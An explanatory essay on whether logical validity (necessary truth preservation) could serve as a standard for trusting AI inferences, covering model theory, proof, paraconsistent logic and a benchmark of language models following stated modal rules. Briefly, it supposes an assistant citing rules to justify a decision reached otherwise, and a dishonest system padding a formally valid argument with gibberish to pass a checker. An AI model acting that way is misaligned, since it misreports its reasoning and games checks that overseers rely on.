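# Necessary truth preservation as a standard for trusting AI inferences, and the problem of ampliative inference

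## What do necessity, validity and ampliative inference mean?

Necessary truth preservation is the property of an argument whose premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Logicians since Aristotle have treated it as central to what it means for one statement to follow from others. Now that people act on conclusions that AI systems reach, it could also serve as a test for which of those conclusions to trust. An inference that passed this test could never lead from true information to a false conclusion, but most predictions, diagnoses and scientific conclusions would fail it because they go beyond the information behind them. Philosophers call such inferences ampliative.

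Many of the systems in question are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer a request by generating text piece by piece. Suppose that an assistant of this sort handles two requests on the same day. A shop wants to know whether to give a customer her money back. The assistant looks up the shop's written rule and the order record, and reasons:

- The shop owes a full refund to every customer who has returned an unopened item within 30 days.
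- Ms Ito is a customer who has returned an unopened item within 30 days.
- So the shop owes Ms Ito a full refund.

Later a clinic describes a patient, and the assistant reasons:

- The patient has a sudden high fever, a dry cough and aching muscles.
- Influenza is common in the area this month and usually produces these symptoms.
- So the patient has influenza.

### When an argument is valid

Any piece of reasoning can be written as an argument, a group of sentences in which some, the premises, are meant to support another, the conclusion. *The scope of logic*, a chapter of a textbook from the Open Logic Project, defines validity through counterexamples. A counterexample to an argument with premises B₁, …, Bₙ and conclusion A is a possible case in which all the premises are true and A is false. If no counterexample exists, A is a consequence of the premises and the argument is valid. Even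 one far-fetched counterexample makes the argument invalid. For now, a "case" can be any situation that someone could describe without contradiction, though logicians disagree about which cases should count.

The refund argument has no counterexample. A counterexample would need a shop that owes a refund to every customer of a certain sort but owes nothing to Ms Ito, who is a customer of that sort, and that is a contradiction. The diagnosis does have a counterexample, in which the patient has caught a different virus that causes the same fever, cough and aches. Both premises are then true and the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid. "Invalid" is a milder criticism in logic than in everyday use, and the Open Logic Project notes that many good arguments are invalid.

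According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, contemporary accounts require the premises of a valid argument to lead to its conclusion formally as well as necessarily, which means that validity depends on the structure of the sentences and not on their subject. The refund argument has the structure "every F is G; a is F; so a is G", which is valid whatever F, G and a stand for. If the order record had described a kettle returned after 12 days, the premises would still have guaranteed the conclusion, but only because a kettle is an item and 12 is less than 30. A program that checked only structure could not derive the conclusion until someone added those facts as premises.

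Validity has little to do with whether the premises or conclusion are true. One of the textbook's examples has the premises that oranges are either fruit or musical instruments and that they are not fruit, and concludes that they are musical instruments. That argument is valid even though its conclusion is false. Another example has the premises that London is in England and Beijing is in China, and concludes that Paris is in France. All three sentences are true, but the argument is invalid because Paris could secede from France while both premises stayed true. The facts alone settle whether an argument is valid only when its premises are true and its conclusion is false, because the actual world is then a counterexample that shows the argument is invalid. No number of true conclusions can show that an argument is valid.

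A person therefore needs true premises as well as a valid argument to learn that the conclusion is true. A valid argument whose premises are all true is called sound, and its conclusion is always true. If the warehouse logged somebody else's parcel under Ms Ito's name, the argument for her refund is still valid, but its second premise is false and the shop may owe her nothing. Checking the argument's logic would not reveal that mistake.

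### Conclusions that go beyond the premises

Philosophers usually sort inferences into deduction, induction and abduction. In deduction, the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion, as with the refund. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives an example of induction: 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, Louise is a Flemish college student, so Louise speaks both. She may belong to the other 4 per cent. The entry's example of abduction concerns Tim and Harry, who had ended their friendship after a terrible row. Someone sees them jogging together and infers that they have made up, because that is the best explanation that comes to mind. The conclusion is justified by how it explains what the observer saw, which is why philosophers also call abduction "inference to the best explanation". Induction, on the entry's account,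 appeals only to observed frequencies.

Physicians are said to diagnose mostly by abduction, choosing the illness that best explains the symptoms. The assistant may have reached its diagnosis that way, or it may have used induction, relying only on a statistic about how many patients with these symptoms turn out to have influenza. We can't tell which from the sentences alone.

The threefold division goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce, an American logician and physical scientist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, logicians before about 1865 commonly recognised only two classes of argument, the necessary and the probable. Peirce split the probable class in two by rearranging the parts of a valid argument about balls in an urn.

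| Type | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the balls in this urn are red. All the balls in this sample come from this urn. | All the balls in this sample are red. |
| Induction | All the balls in this sample are red. All the balls in this sample come from this urn. | All the balls in this urn are red. |
| Abduction | All the balls in this urn are red. All the balls in this sample are red. | All the balls in this sample come from this urn. |

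The induction fails if the urn holds a green ball that wasn't in the sample, and the abduction fails if the red balls came from some other urn. Peirce thought of abduction as a kind of educated guess that gives an inquirer a hypothesis to test later. Philosophers today mostly use the word for reasoning that is supposed to justify believing the hypothesis, which is the sense relevant to whether to trust a diagnosis.

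Peirce called deductive reasoning "explicative" because he held that its conclusion brings out something already in the facts the premises state. In induction and abduction the conclusion states different facts, so the reasoning amplifies what the reasoner knows, if it goes well, and this is why he called it "ampliative". For example, somebody who has watched the tide rise many times concludes that it will rise again, though the next tide is not among those already seen. David Hume's problem of induction is whether anything can justify such reasoning.

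The two kinds of inference can be hard to separate in practice. As OpenStax's *Types of Inferences* points out, people often know the premises of their deductive arguments only by induction. The assistant learned from a record that Ms Ito had returned the item unopened, and trusting the record means inferring, ampliatively, that whoever made the entry got it right. The final step to the refund is valid, but most of the risk lies in that earlier inference.

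### What new information can undo

Deduction also differs from the other two in how new information affects it. A consequence relation is monotonic if adding premises never removes a conclusion, and the relation the textbook defines is monotonic. To see why, suppose that A follows from a set of premises S, and that T contains everything in S plus some new premises. A counterexample to the new argument would be a case in which everything in T is true and A is false. Everything in S would also be true in that case, so it would be a counterexample to the old argument, which has none. So A follows from T as well.

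Ampliative inference works differently, as the standard example of a bird called Tweety shows. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic*, people who know that birds usually fly and that Tweety is a bird infer that Tweety flies. When they learn that Tweety is a penguin, they withdraw the conclusion, even though birds do usually fly and Tweety is still a bird. *Non-monotonic inference* (2005), an encyclopedia article, calls such conclusions provisional because new information can lead a reasoner to withdraw them while every original premise stands.

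By contrast, the argument from "all birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" to "Tweety flies" is valid, and it remains valid after we learn about penguins. We learn only that the premise "all birds fly" is false. Similarly, if the shop never refunds sale items and Ms Ito bought hers in a sale, the rule as the assistant stated it was false, but the step from the rule to the refund was still valid. The diagnosis is different because a positive test for another virus could remove the reason for drawing the conclusion while leaving both premises true.

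Anyone who vouches for a machine's conclusions needs to check an argument's validity only once, because new information can't make a valid argument invalid. But their approval of an ampliative inference depends on the information they have, and it may no longer hold when they learn more.

### Arguments and inferences

Arguments and inferences are different things. An argument is a set of sentences, and it has no author, date or cause. An inference is something a reasoner or program does when it reaches a conclusion from some information. The Open Logic Project warns students not to write that premises infer a conclusion, because people infer conclusions, whereas premises stand in relations to them.

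Validity is defined for arguments, so to test an AI system's inference for validity, someone must first match the inference with an argument and decide which sentences count as its premises. Language models often supply a candidate argument in their chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before or with its answer. Anyone can search that argument for counterexamples, but even a flawless argument does not show that the model used those steps to reach its answer. The assistant might have approved Ms Ito's refund because it approves nearly all refunds, and then cited the rule and the record to justify the decision.

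### Three meanings of "valid"

"Valid" has a different meaning in psychology, education and the social sciences than in logic. In those fields, a measurement is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. For example, a set of logic puzzles is a poor measure of a model's reasoning if the model's training data included the puzzles and their answers, because a high score may then reflect memorization.

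Engineers have an official definition of validation, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopts in its guidance on managing the risks of AI. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines validation as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence", that a system has met "the requirements for a specific intended use or application". The wording comes from the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, an international vocabulary for quality management. NIST puts "valid and reliable" at the base of its list of what makes an AI system trustworthy, and it uses "valid" in this sense, not in the logical sense of having no counterexamples.

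Validation is closely related to verification. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for public comment, defines verification as checking that a product meets the specifications its makers were working to, and validation as checking that it meets its users' needs. The outline lists the validity of an evaluation method as a separate term. Usage of these terms is not settled. The International Organization for Standardization issued a new edition of its vocabulary, *Quality management* (2026), in May. In August, ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) announced another NIST draft, and NIST invited comments on how to define these terms.

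A program can be valid in one sense but not the other. A hospital could validate a diagnostic program on good evidence that it serves its purpose, even though almost all of its inferences are logically invalid. A program that drew only logically valid inferences could still fail validation there because it never reached a diagnosis. From here on, "valid" means logically valid unless stated otherwise.

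### What a specification has to do

A specification is a precise statement of what a system's output must satisfy, against which someone can check the output. If necessary truth preservation is to be the specification for trusting an AI system's inferences, it has four demands to meet:

1. It must be precise enough that competent people who apply it to the same inference reach the same verdict.
2. It must be checkable, by a person or a program, at a bearable cost and before anyone acts on the conclusion.
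3. The inferences that people should rely on must satisfy it.
4. The inferences that people should not rely on must fail it.

A rule can meet some of these demands and not others. "Every forecast must come true" is precise, but nobody can check a forecast against it until the outcome is known. "The evidence must be strong enough" is not precise until someone names a threshold, and OpenStax observes that people accept a far lower probability as strong in gambling than in a criminal court. The last two demands are hard only in combination, because a rule that approves every inference accepts all the good ones, and a rule that approves none excludes all the bad ones.

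In NIST's vocabulary, testing whether an argument is valid is verification, while asking whether validity was the right thing to test for is closer to validation, because the answer depends on how people intend to use the conclusion.

Necessary truth preservation looks strongest on checkability, at least for arguments in a formal language. People and AI systems can write proofs in such a language using a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks every step. The early signs are mixed on whether the standard accepts and rejects the right arguments. The refund argument passes, as it should, but so does the argument that oranges are musical instruments. The diagnosis fails, although a doctor who heard those symptoms in an influenza season might well act on it. Even the standard's precision is incomplete. The Open Logic Project puts its "definition" in quotation marks because it has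 not yet explained what a case is, and two checkers who admit different cases can reach different verdicts on the same argument.

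## Which kind of necessity would the specification use?

Suppose an assistant in a laboratory infers that a sample is H₂O from the premise that it is water. A chemist can see no way for the premise to be true and the conclusion false. But someone who knew no chemistry could describe, without contradicting himself, a case in which the sample is water and water turns out to be some other compound. The chemist would accept the argument and the other person would reject it, because they disagree about what "can" means when they ask whether the premise can be true while the conclusion is false.

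### Metaphysical, conceptual and a priori necessity

Metaphysical necessity is truth in every possible world, meaning every way things could have been. Many philosophers think water is H₂O in all of them, because a liquid made of something else would not be water, however similar it looked. If they are right, the laboratory's argument necessarily preserves truth. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on logical consequence, the argument still seems far from deductively valid, since people had to investigate the world to find out what water is. A grader using the metaphysical reading would have to pass this inference even if an assistant had drawn it in 1700, when nobody had any reason to accept it.

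Conceptual necessity is narrower. It requires the premises to guarantee the conclusion through the meanings of the words, so the water argument fails. The encyclopedia's example of an argument that passes is "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son, so Peter is Greg's cousin". The step from "returned after 12 days" to "returned within 30 days" also passes. However, the philosopher W. V. Quine found no clear line between truths that hold by meaning and truths that hold because of how the world is, and graders would soon run into the same problem. For example, they would have to decide whether "unopened" means that the seal is intact, or whether an intact seal is only good evidence that nobody has opened the box.

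A third option is to require that people could know a priori, meaning without relying on experience, that the conclusion follows. This standard rules out the water argument and admits the one about cousins, as conceptual necessity does. Graders could apply it without running experiments, though they might have to do a great deal of mathematics.

Some logicians have done without any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Truth* (2006) describes a traditional reading of Aristotle on which a conclusion follows "of necessity" when the argument is an instance of a general pattern that has no exceptions among actual things. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski seems to have held much the same view, which doesn't involve other possible worlds. But which conclusions follow then depends on what counts as a pattern.

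### Form and the choice of logical words

"If a widow runs, then a female runs" is as necessary, and as easy to know without experience, as any sentence. The encyclopedia's entry on logical truth adapts it from the medieval logician Albert of Saxony and compares it with "If a widow runs, then a log runs", which has the same form and is false. Most logicians conclude that the first sentence is not a truth of logic. They likewise count an argument as valid only if every argument of the same form is valid. Adding that requirement gives the following results for the four arguments discussed so far.

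| Argument | Metaphysical | Conceptual | A priori | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's rule and Ms Ito's return, so a refund | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Mother's brother's son, so cousin | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Water, so H₂O | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Fever, cough and aches, so influenza | fails | fails | fails | fails |

For the argument about cousins to fail the last test, logicians have to say which words belong to the form of a sentence and which can be swapped for others. Otherwise "x is y's mother's brother's son, so x is y's cousin" also counts as a pattern, and all its instances preserve truth. The words that belong to the form are called the logical vocabulary. Everybody includes "if", "and", "not", "some" and "all", but logicians have no agreed principle for choosing the rest.

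Tarski suggested that an expression is logical if it still applies to exactly the same things however the members of a group change places. "Is identical to" passes this test because each person is still identical to themselves and to nobody else. "Is the mother of" fails because the exchange can put people who aren't mother and child in the places of a pair who are. The standard counterexample is "male widow", which passes because it applies to nobody in any group, though it isn't part of logic. If it counted as a logical expression, "there are no male widows" would be a truth of logic. Some philosophers have responded by giving up the idea of logical form altogether, while others accept a looser criterion, such as how useful a word is in systematising scientific reasoning.

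People who write a specification can avoid much of this problem by stipulating a list of logical terms, and Tarski allowed in 1936 that different choices might be admissible. Some arguments then need extra premises, and someone has to check that each one is true. With the usual short list, "the bag is red, so it is coloured" is invalid until someone adds that whatever is red is coloured, just as the kettle argument needed the premise that a kettle is an item.

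### Tarski's definition

Tarski also gave the standard mathematical account of validity. In its modern form it uses models. A model M has two parts: a nonempty set D, called the domain, and an interpretation I, which assigns a member of D to each name and a subset of D to each simple predicate, such as "is a customer". The sentence Fa ("a is F") is true in M if I(a) ∈ I(F). The sentence ∀x(Fx → Gx) ("every F is G") is true in M if I(F) ⊆ I(G). If we write M ⊨ A for "A is true in M", and Γ for a set of premises, then

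Γ ⊨ A if and only if, for every model M, if M ⊨ B for every B in Γ, then M ⊨ A.

The logical words keep their meaning in every model, and everything else can vary.

The refund argument has the premises ∀x(Fx → Gx) and Fa and the conclusion Ga. In any model where both premises are true, I(a) is in I(F) and every member of I(F) is in I(G), so I(a) is in I(G) and the conclusion is true. This assumes nothing else about the model, so the argument is valid.

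Now suppose the assistant reasons backwards: the shop owes a refund to every customer who has returned an unopened item within 30 days, and it owes Ms Ito a refund, so she has returned an unopened item within 30 days. The premises are ∀x(Fx → Gx) and Ga, and the conclusion is Fa. A countermodel needs only two customers:

- D = {1, 2}
- I(a) = 1
- I(F) = {2}
- I(G) = {1, 2}

Every member of {2} is in {1, 2}, so the first premise is true. The second is true because 1 is in {1, 2}. But 1 is not in {2}, so the conclusion is false. In ordinary terms, Ms Ito's kettle might have been faulty, and the shop might owe her the money for that reason. The water argument has a smaller countermodel, which contains one object. That object is in the set for "water", and the set for "H₂O" is empty.

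### What a model stands for

That last countermodel could be read as a possible world in which water is not H₂O, or as the actual world with a new meaning for "H₂O". The philosopher John Etchemendy argued in *The Concept of Logical Consequence* (1990) that Tarski's definition fails as an analysis of logical consequence on either reading.

On the first reading, which he called representational, the words keep their meanings and each model stands for a way the world could be. Truth in all models is then truth in all possible worlds, so "if Fido is a dog, then he is not a horse" becomes a truth of logic and formality is lost. On the second, interpretational reading, the world stays as it is and only the meanings change, so necessity is lost instead. MacFarlane (2000), in *What is Modeled by Truth in All Models?*, sets out the argument with a sentence about order: if a relation such as "comes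 before" is transitive and nothing comes before itself, then there is something that nothing comes before. This must be true if there are finitely many things, because someone who kept stepping back to an earlier thing would never meet the same one twice and would eventually run out. It is false of the positive and negative whole numbers, which have no first member.

A finitist believes that only finitely many things exist. She can consistently add that the sentence about order is not a logical truth, since its truth depends on how many things there are. Yet if models only reinterpret words in the actual world, her belief implies that no model makes the sentence false. So "true in all models" and "logically true" cannot mean the same thing. Etchemendy's argument requires only that finitism be intelligible, not that it be correct.

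The logicians Stewart Shapiro and William Hanson reply by varying both, so that a model gives the words some possible meaning in some possible world. This answers the first finitist, because infinitely many things could have existed even if they don't. MacFarlane thinks the problem returns, since a stricter finitist can say that there *could not* be infinitely many things and still deny that the sentence is a truth of logic. If Shapiro answers that he means logical possibility, he is using the notion he set out to explain. MacFarlane's own answer is that the values a name can take depend on what kind of expression a name is, not on what exists or might exist. Similarly, the coordinate system fixes a ship's possible latitudes regardless of where ships can sail.

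Etchemendy's argument matters less to a grader than to a philosopher of language, because it is about what "valid" means, and a specification needs only the right verdicts. The encyclopedia's entry on logical truth draws a comparison with computability. Mathematicians define a class of functions purely in arithmetic and identify it with the functions that a person or machine could compute by following rules. Nearly everyone accepts that the two descriptions pick out the same functions, though hardly anyone thinks they mean the same thing.

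### Proofs, and an argument that the verdicts agree

On the proof-theoretic view, a rival account of validity that does not use models, an argument is valid if there is a proof of its conclusion from its premises. A proof is a series of small steps, each of which follows an accepted rule. A reader who has grounds for the premises gains grounds for the conclusion by following the steps. The German logician Gerhard Gentzen thought of some of the rules as definitions. For example, the rule that "A and B" may be inferred from A together with B defines "and".

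Some sets of rules define unusable connectives. In 1960 Arthur Prior, a logician from New Zealand, invented the connective "tonk", with two rules: from A, infer "A tonk B"; from "A tonk B", infer B. Together, these rules let anyone infer any statement from any other in two steps. A checker that accepted whatever rules an AI system introduced would therefore be worthless, even if it applied them perfectly. Logicians have proposed various restrictions on rules to exclude such connectives.

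So there are two standards, and we would like to know whether they agree with each other and with what people had in mind before either existed. There is a particular worry about models. Each domain is a set, but the collection of all sets is too large to be a set, so no model represents the whole mathematical universe. An argument might preserve truth in every model and still fail in reality. The logician Georg Kreisel answered this with his "squeezing argument", which *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) traces to a paper of 1967. Consider arguments in first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some" as applied to individual things. Let D be the arguments that have a proof in some standard system, Val the arguments that preserve truth in every structure whatever, whether or not it is a set, and V the arguments that preserve truth in every model. Then:

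1. D ⊆ Val, because each rule of the system plainly preserves truth and a chain of such steps does too.
2. Val ⊆ V, because an argument that preserves truth in every structure preserves it in those that are sets.
3. V ⊆ D, because of the completeness theorem for first-order logic, which Kurt Gödel proved: every argument that is valid in Tarski's sense has a proof.

The three classes are therefore the same, so Val has an exact boundary even though its informal definition was vague about how large a structure could be.

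Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, warns against reading too much into this. Kreisel's argument starts from the idea of preserving truth in all structures, which has already replaced a jumble of intuitions about "what follows". People who think that premises must be relevant to a conclusion, or that the water argument is fine as it stands, could have sharpened those intuitions differently. The third step also fails for second-order logic, which generalises about properties as well as things, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no sound proof system for it is complete. For first-order logic, though, a specification can use either models or proofs and get the same verdicts.

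### Nonsensical proofs of true theorems

Suppose someone asks an AI system to prove that there are infinitely many primes, and it answers, "The shop sells kettles. So there are infinitely many primes."

The conclusion is true in every possible world, so there is no world where the premise is true and the conclusion is false. The argument therefore passes the bare modal test, and it would pass with any other premise in place of the one about kettles. A grader who used this test would give full marks to every supposed proof of a true theorem, and would have to know whether the theorem was true before marking anything. If the mathematical claim were false, the argument would fail as long as its premises were possible, so the test does provide some information, but only about the conclusion.

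Formality is the first part of the repair. "Prime" is not a logical word, so a model may reinterpret it. In a model whose only member is the shop, where the shop sells kettles and the set for "prime" is empty, the premise is true but there are no primes, so the argument is invalid. To make it valid, the system must add as premises the axioms of arithmetic that its reasoning uses, such as those governing addition and multiplication. Every model of those axioms has a prime beyond each number. Stating the axioms also shows the reader what the theorem depends on.

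A dishonest or confused system could still meet the model-theoretic standard without proving its conclusion. "Here are the axioms of arithmetic; so there is a prime beyond every number" is a valid one-step argument, and it would stay valid with a page of gibberish between the axioms and the theorem, because validity depends only on the premises and the conclusion. The theorem follows if it is true in every model of the axioms, but only a proof shows that the system has established it. To reject the gibberish, graders have to use the proof-theoretic standard and require that every line be an axiom or come from earlier lines by a rule on a fixed list.

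Even then, a truth of logic follows from any premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic* gives this example: the moon is made of green cheese, so either it is raining in Ecuador now or it is not. This argument is valid in classical logic, the standard system described so far.

### Contradictory premises

Classical logic has a matching result for premises. If they contradict each other, no case makes them all true, so there can be no counterexample and every conclusion follows. Logicians call this explosion. It does not depend on a quirk of the definition, because four ordinary steps lead to the same place. Suppose that one field in the shop's record marks Ms Ito's kettle as unopened and another marks it as opened:

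1. The kettle is unopened.
2. The kettle is not unopened.
3. Either the kettle is unopened or the shop owes Ms Ito a million yen. (From 1.)
4. The shop owes Ms Ito a million yen. (From 2 and 3.)

The last step is a disjunctive syllogism, which rules out one of two alternatives and keeps the other. According to *Paraconsistent Logics*, an encyclopedia article, a derivation of this kind seems to date from the twelfth century, and Aristotle's logic was not explosive.

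This is a serious problem for AI systems that draw on company policies, medical databases or the web, where contradictions are common. A checker that tested only for validity would approve anything such a system concluded from contradictory premises. The simplest remedy is to check the premises for contradictions first, as Amazon's checking service does, and refuse to certify anything until someone has resolved them. The other is to use a different logic.

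A logic is paraconsistent if it rejects explosion, the rule that a contradiction entails everything. The American logician J. Michael Dunn built one by letting a sentence be true only, false only, both, or neither. "Not A" is at least true whenever A is at least false. Suppose A is both true and false, and B is false only. Then A and "not A" are both at least true and B is not, so explosion fails. Disjunctive syllogism, which infers B from "A or B" and "not A", fails in the same case, because "A or B" is at least true whenever A is. This is a serious drawback, because a checker for this logic would reject the argument that oranges are musical instruments, a textbook case of validity, along with many useful arguments of the same form.

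Relevant logics are also paraconsistent, but their designers further require that premises have something to do with conclusions. In such a logic, the premises and conclusion must share at least one simple sentence, which excludes both the million yen example and the Ecuador weather example. This is a minimum, and some odd-looking arguments satisfy it. Relevant logicians also object to adding premises that play no part in deriving the conclusion, so their consequence relation is not monotonic. Monotonicity failed for a different reason in the Tweety example, where the new premise was highly relevant and counted against the conclusion.

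Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) put a paraconsistent logic to practical use in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*. Their program asks a language model whether it can verify each simple statement and, separately, whether it can refute it, and a formal reasoner works with both answers. They ran a prototype on a medication-safety database with 228 asserted statements and 712 that followed from them. It found 92 contradictions that corresponded to medically significant errors, such as the inference that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. In classical logic, any one of these contradictions would have entailed every statement in the language, including every statement about dosages. The paraconsistent logic prevented this, so the rest of the database remained usable. But a contradiction shows only that something is wrong, and a pharmacist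 would still have to find out which side to believe.

### One logic or several

Beall and Restall (2005) hold that more than one of these logics is correct, even if they disagree about the same argument. Their view, logical pluralism, starts from a schema given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Pluralism*: an argument is validₓ if and only if its conclusion is true in every caseₓ in which its premises are true. A "case" can be a Tarskian model, a possible world, or a situation that is incomplete or inconsistent, and each choice yields a different logic. Beall and Restall accept only choices that make the resulting relation necessary, formal and binding on how people reason. Several choices meet those conditions, and Beall and Restall see no reason to treat any one of them as the real meaning of "valid".

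In *What logical pluralism cannot be*, Keefe denies that the different versions of the schema are all acceptable ways of making logical consequence precise. Graham Priest, who thinks there is one true logic, says it should cover all cases of every kind. Beall and Restall reply that such a strict logic might contain only "A, so A". Priest doesn't think it would shrink that far, because the meaning of "and" guarantees that A holds in any situation where "A and B" holds.

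The objection that matters most for certification comes from Stephen Read, a British historian of logic. Suppose that two logics are both correct, that B follows from A in one of them but not in the other, and that we know A is true. Read thinks we should obviously conclude B. But then only the first logic settles the question we cared about, so the two were never equals. *Rivalry, Normativity, and the Collapse of Logical Pluralism* (Stei 2017) develops a more general version of this argument against a whole family of pluralist views. Pluralists have replies, and the dispute is still open.

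A certificate has to name its logic, no matter who is right. Two graders can check and agree on the claim "valid in classical first-order logic, with these axioms" even if one of them thinks classical logic is mistaken. But Read's question returns when someone has to decide whether to act on the conclusion of an argument that is valid in one logic and invalid in another. Checking the argument against the specification can't settle that question, because whoever chose the specification's logic has already answered it.

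### Whether language models keep to a stated logic

Once people have chosen a logic, they can tell a language model to use it. *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026) tested whether models follow this instruction, using modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly". In its standard semantics, "necessarily q" is true at a world if q is true at every world accessible from it, meaning every world that is possible relative to it. Different rules about which worlds are accessible make different arguments valid.

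The argument "necessarily q, so it is necessary that necessarily q" is valid if accessibility is transitive, so that any world accessible in two steps is also accessible in one. It is invalid if accessibility only has to be reflexive (every world has access to itself) and symmetric (access always runs both ways). The paper gives a countermodel with three worlds, 0, 1 and 2, in which 0 and 1 have access to each other, as do 1 and 2, but 0 and 2 do not. In this model, q is true at 0 and 1 and false at 2. Only 0 and 1 are accessible from 0, so "necessarily q" is true at 0. But 2 is accessible from 1, so "necessarily q" is false at 1. Since 1 is accessible from 0, it is not necessary at 0 that necessarily q.

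Each test item was a pair of problems with the same premises and conclusion but different stated rules, so that the correct answer to one was the reverse of the other. A model scored on a pair only if it got both problems right. In the main set of 160 pairs, half contrasted symmetry with transitivity, and half varied whether objects could appear or disappear between one world and the next. Andrieu and Sileo balanced the set so that, under each rule, the correct answer was "yes" as often as "no". Random answers would score 25 per cent on average, a model that ignored the rule would score zero, and the best strategy that used the rule but not the formula would score 50 per cent.

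| Model | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, direct answer | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, direct answer | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, direct answer | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, direct answer | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, direct answer | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning first | 88.1% |

The weakest scores did not come from random guessing. DeepSeek V4 Flash mostly judged the formula as if the rule weren't there, changing its answer between the two halves in only about 6 per cent of a wider set of 400 pairs about accessibility. Without a rule, the models' answers tended to fit one or another familiar modal logic, but those defaults did not reliably predict their mistakes when a rule was present. Sonnet's score understates its logical ability because it often failed to give a plain yes or no. It got about 90 per cent of pairs right where both its answers were readable.

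The last row matters most for current practice, because people who care about an answer usually let the model reason before it replies. Reasoning produced a very large gain with the same prompts. However, only one model attempted the main set with reasoning, and each model answered each problem only once. The problems were also written in stilted English that spelled out every rule. On the wider accessibility set, reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 18 to 64 per cent, but it still got more than a third of the pairs wrong.

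Written reasoning can also contain errors that are easy to miss. In an earlier trial, GPT-4.1 had to judge whether a statement was valid under the rule that every world has access to itself. It wrote a short, fluent derivation that treated this rule as transitivity, and wrongly declared the statement valid. Andrieu and Sileo took the correct answers from automated theorem provers, which returned a proof or a countermodel for each problem. They discarded 15 candidate problems on which the provers ran out of time.

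## Can a machine check that an inference is valid?

The theorem provers behind Andrieu and Sileo's answer key could finish a problem by finding a proof, finding a countermodel, or running out of time. Faster computers would not eliminate timeouts, because no program can always determine from an argument alone whether it is valid. If a machine is also given a proof, it only has to check the proof, which is routine.

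### Deciding by truth table

Propositional logic deals with whole sentences and the words "and", "or", "if" and "not". A program can check whether any argument in it is valid by building a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the simple sentences. In the argument about oranges, let A be "oranges are fruit" and B be "oranges are musical instruments".

| A | B | Premise: A or B | Premise: not A | Conclusion: B |
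|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | true |
| true | false | true | false | false |
| false | true | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | true | false |

Both premises are true only in the third row, and the conclusion is true there too. No row is a counterexample, so the argument is valid.

Each additional simple sentence doubles the number of rows, so n sentences need 2ⁿ rows. With 30 sentences the table has about a billion rows, which a computer checking a billion rows a second would finish in about a second. With 60 it would need 36 years, and with 100 about 40 trillion years. Practical programs skip most of the table by trying a few values at a time and, when those values lead to a contradiction, ruling out every row that contains them. Logicians call propositional validity decidable because even checking every row eventually gives the right answer, yes or no.

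### Why no program decides first-order validity

The argument for Ms Ito's refund needs first-order logic because it depends on the word "every". A model in this logic can have any number of members, even infinitely many, so no table can list all the cases. Gödel's completeness theorem shows that every valid argument in this logic has a finite proof. A program can therefore generate all strings of symbols in order of length and test whether each one is a proof of the conclusion from the premises. The program will eventually find a proof and stop if the argument is valid, but it will search forever if the argument is invalid. While it is still running, we can't tell from how long it has run whether the argument is invalid or the program just hasn't reached the proof yet.

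The program could look for countermodels at the same time, and would soon find the one with two customers that refuted the backwards argument about the refund. But some invalid arguments have no finite countermodel. One example is the finitist's sentence about order, read as an argument from its first part to its second: if "comes before" is transitive and nothing comes before itself, then there is something that nothing comes before. Only an infinite model refutes it, such as the positive and negative whole numbers. A person can see that this argument is invalid, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that no program can identify all such arguments.

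Turing's proof starts from computer programs. Suppose that a program H could tell, for any program and any input, whether the program would eventually halt. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of a program, runs H to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text, and does the opposite: it runs forever if the answer is yes and halts if the answer is no. Given its own text, D halts if and only if it does not halt. So H cannot exist. (Turing's original version concerned whether a machine would ever print a given symbol, which comes to the same thing.)

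To carry this over to logic, we can describe a program in first-order premises, with one giving its starting position and the others giving the effect of each instruction. The conclusion is that the program halts at some step. If the program does halt, the conclusion can be derived from the premises by following the run step by step. If it doesn't, the run is a counterexample. A program that decided validity could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which no program can do.

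### Yes, no, and better guesses

In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) trace the difference between a "yes" and a "no" to the logical form of the two claims. Let R(a, w) be a test that a program can always finish, where a is a problem and w is a candidate answer. The existential, or Σ₁, statement ∃w R(a, w) means that some candidate passes, while the universal, or Π₁, statement ∀w ¬R(a, w) means that every candidate fails.

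The claim that an argument has a proof is existential, so a single proof establishes it, and anyone can check that proof again. Testing candidates one by one can't establish that an argument has no proof, because that claim is universal and there are infinitely many candidates. Reasoning can sometimes rule out all of them at once, for example by giving a countermodel, but no method produces such reasoning for every argument that lacks a proof.

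Kang and Kim prove that even if a language model were trained on all of mathematics, its failure to find a proof would not show that none exists. In their set-up, a proposer offers candidate answers π(a, 1), π(a, 2) and so on to a problem a, up to a budget of b(a) candidates, and a checker tests each one. The system returns "yes" at the first success and "no" if every candidate fails. The functions π and b can be any that a program always finishes computing. A "yes" is always right, but if no program can decide which problems have answers, the system returns "no" for infinitely many problems that have one.

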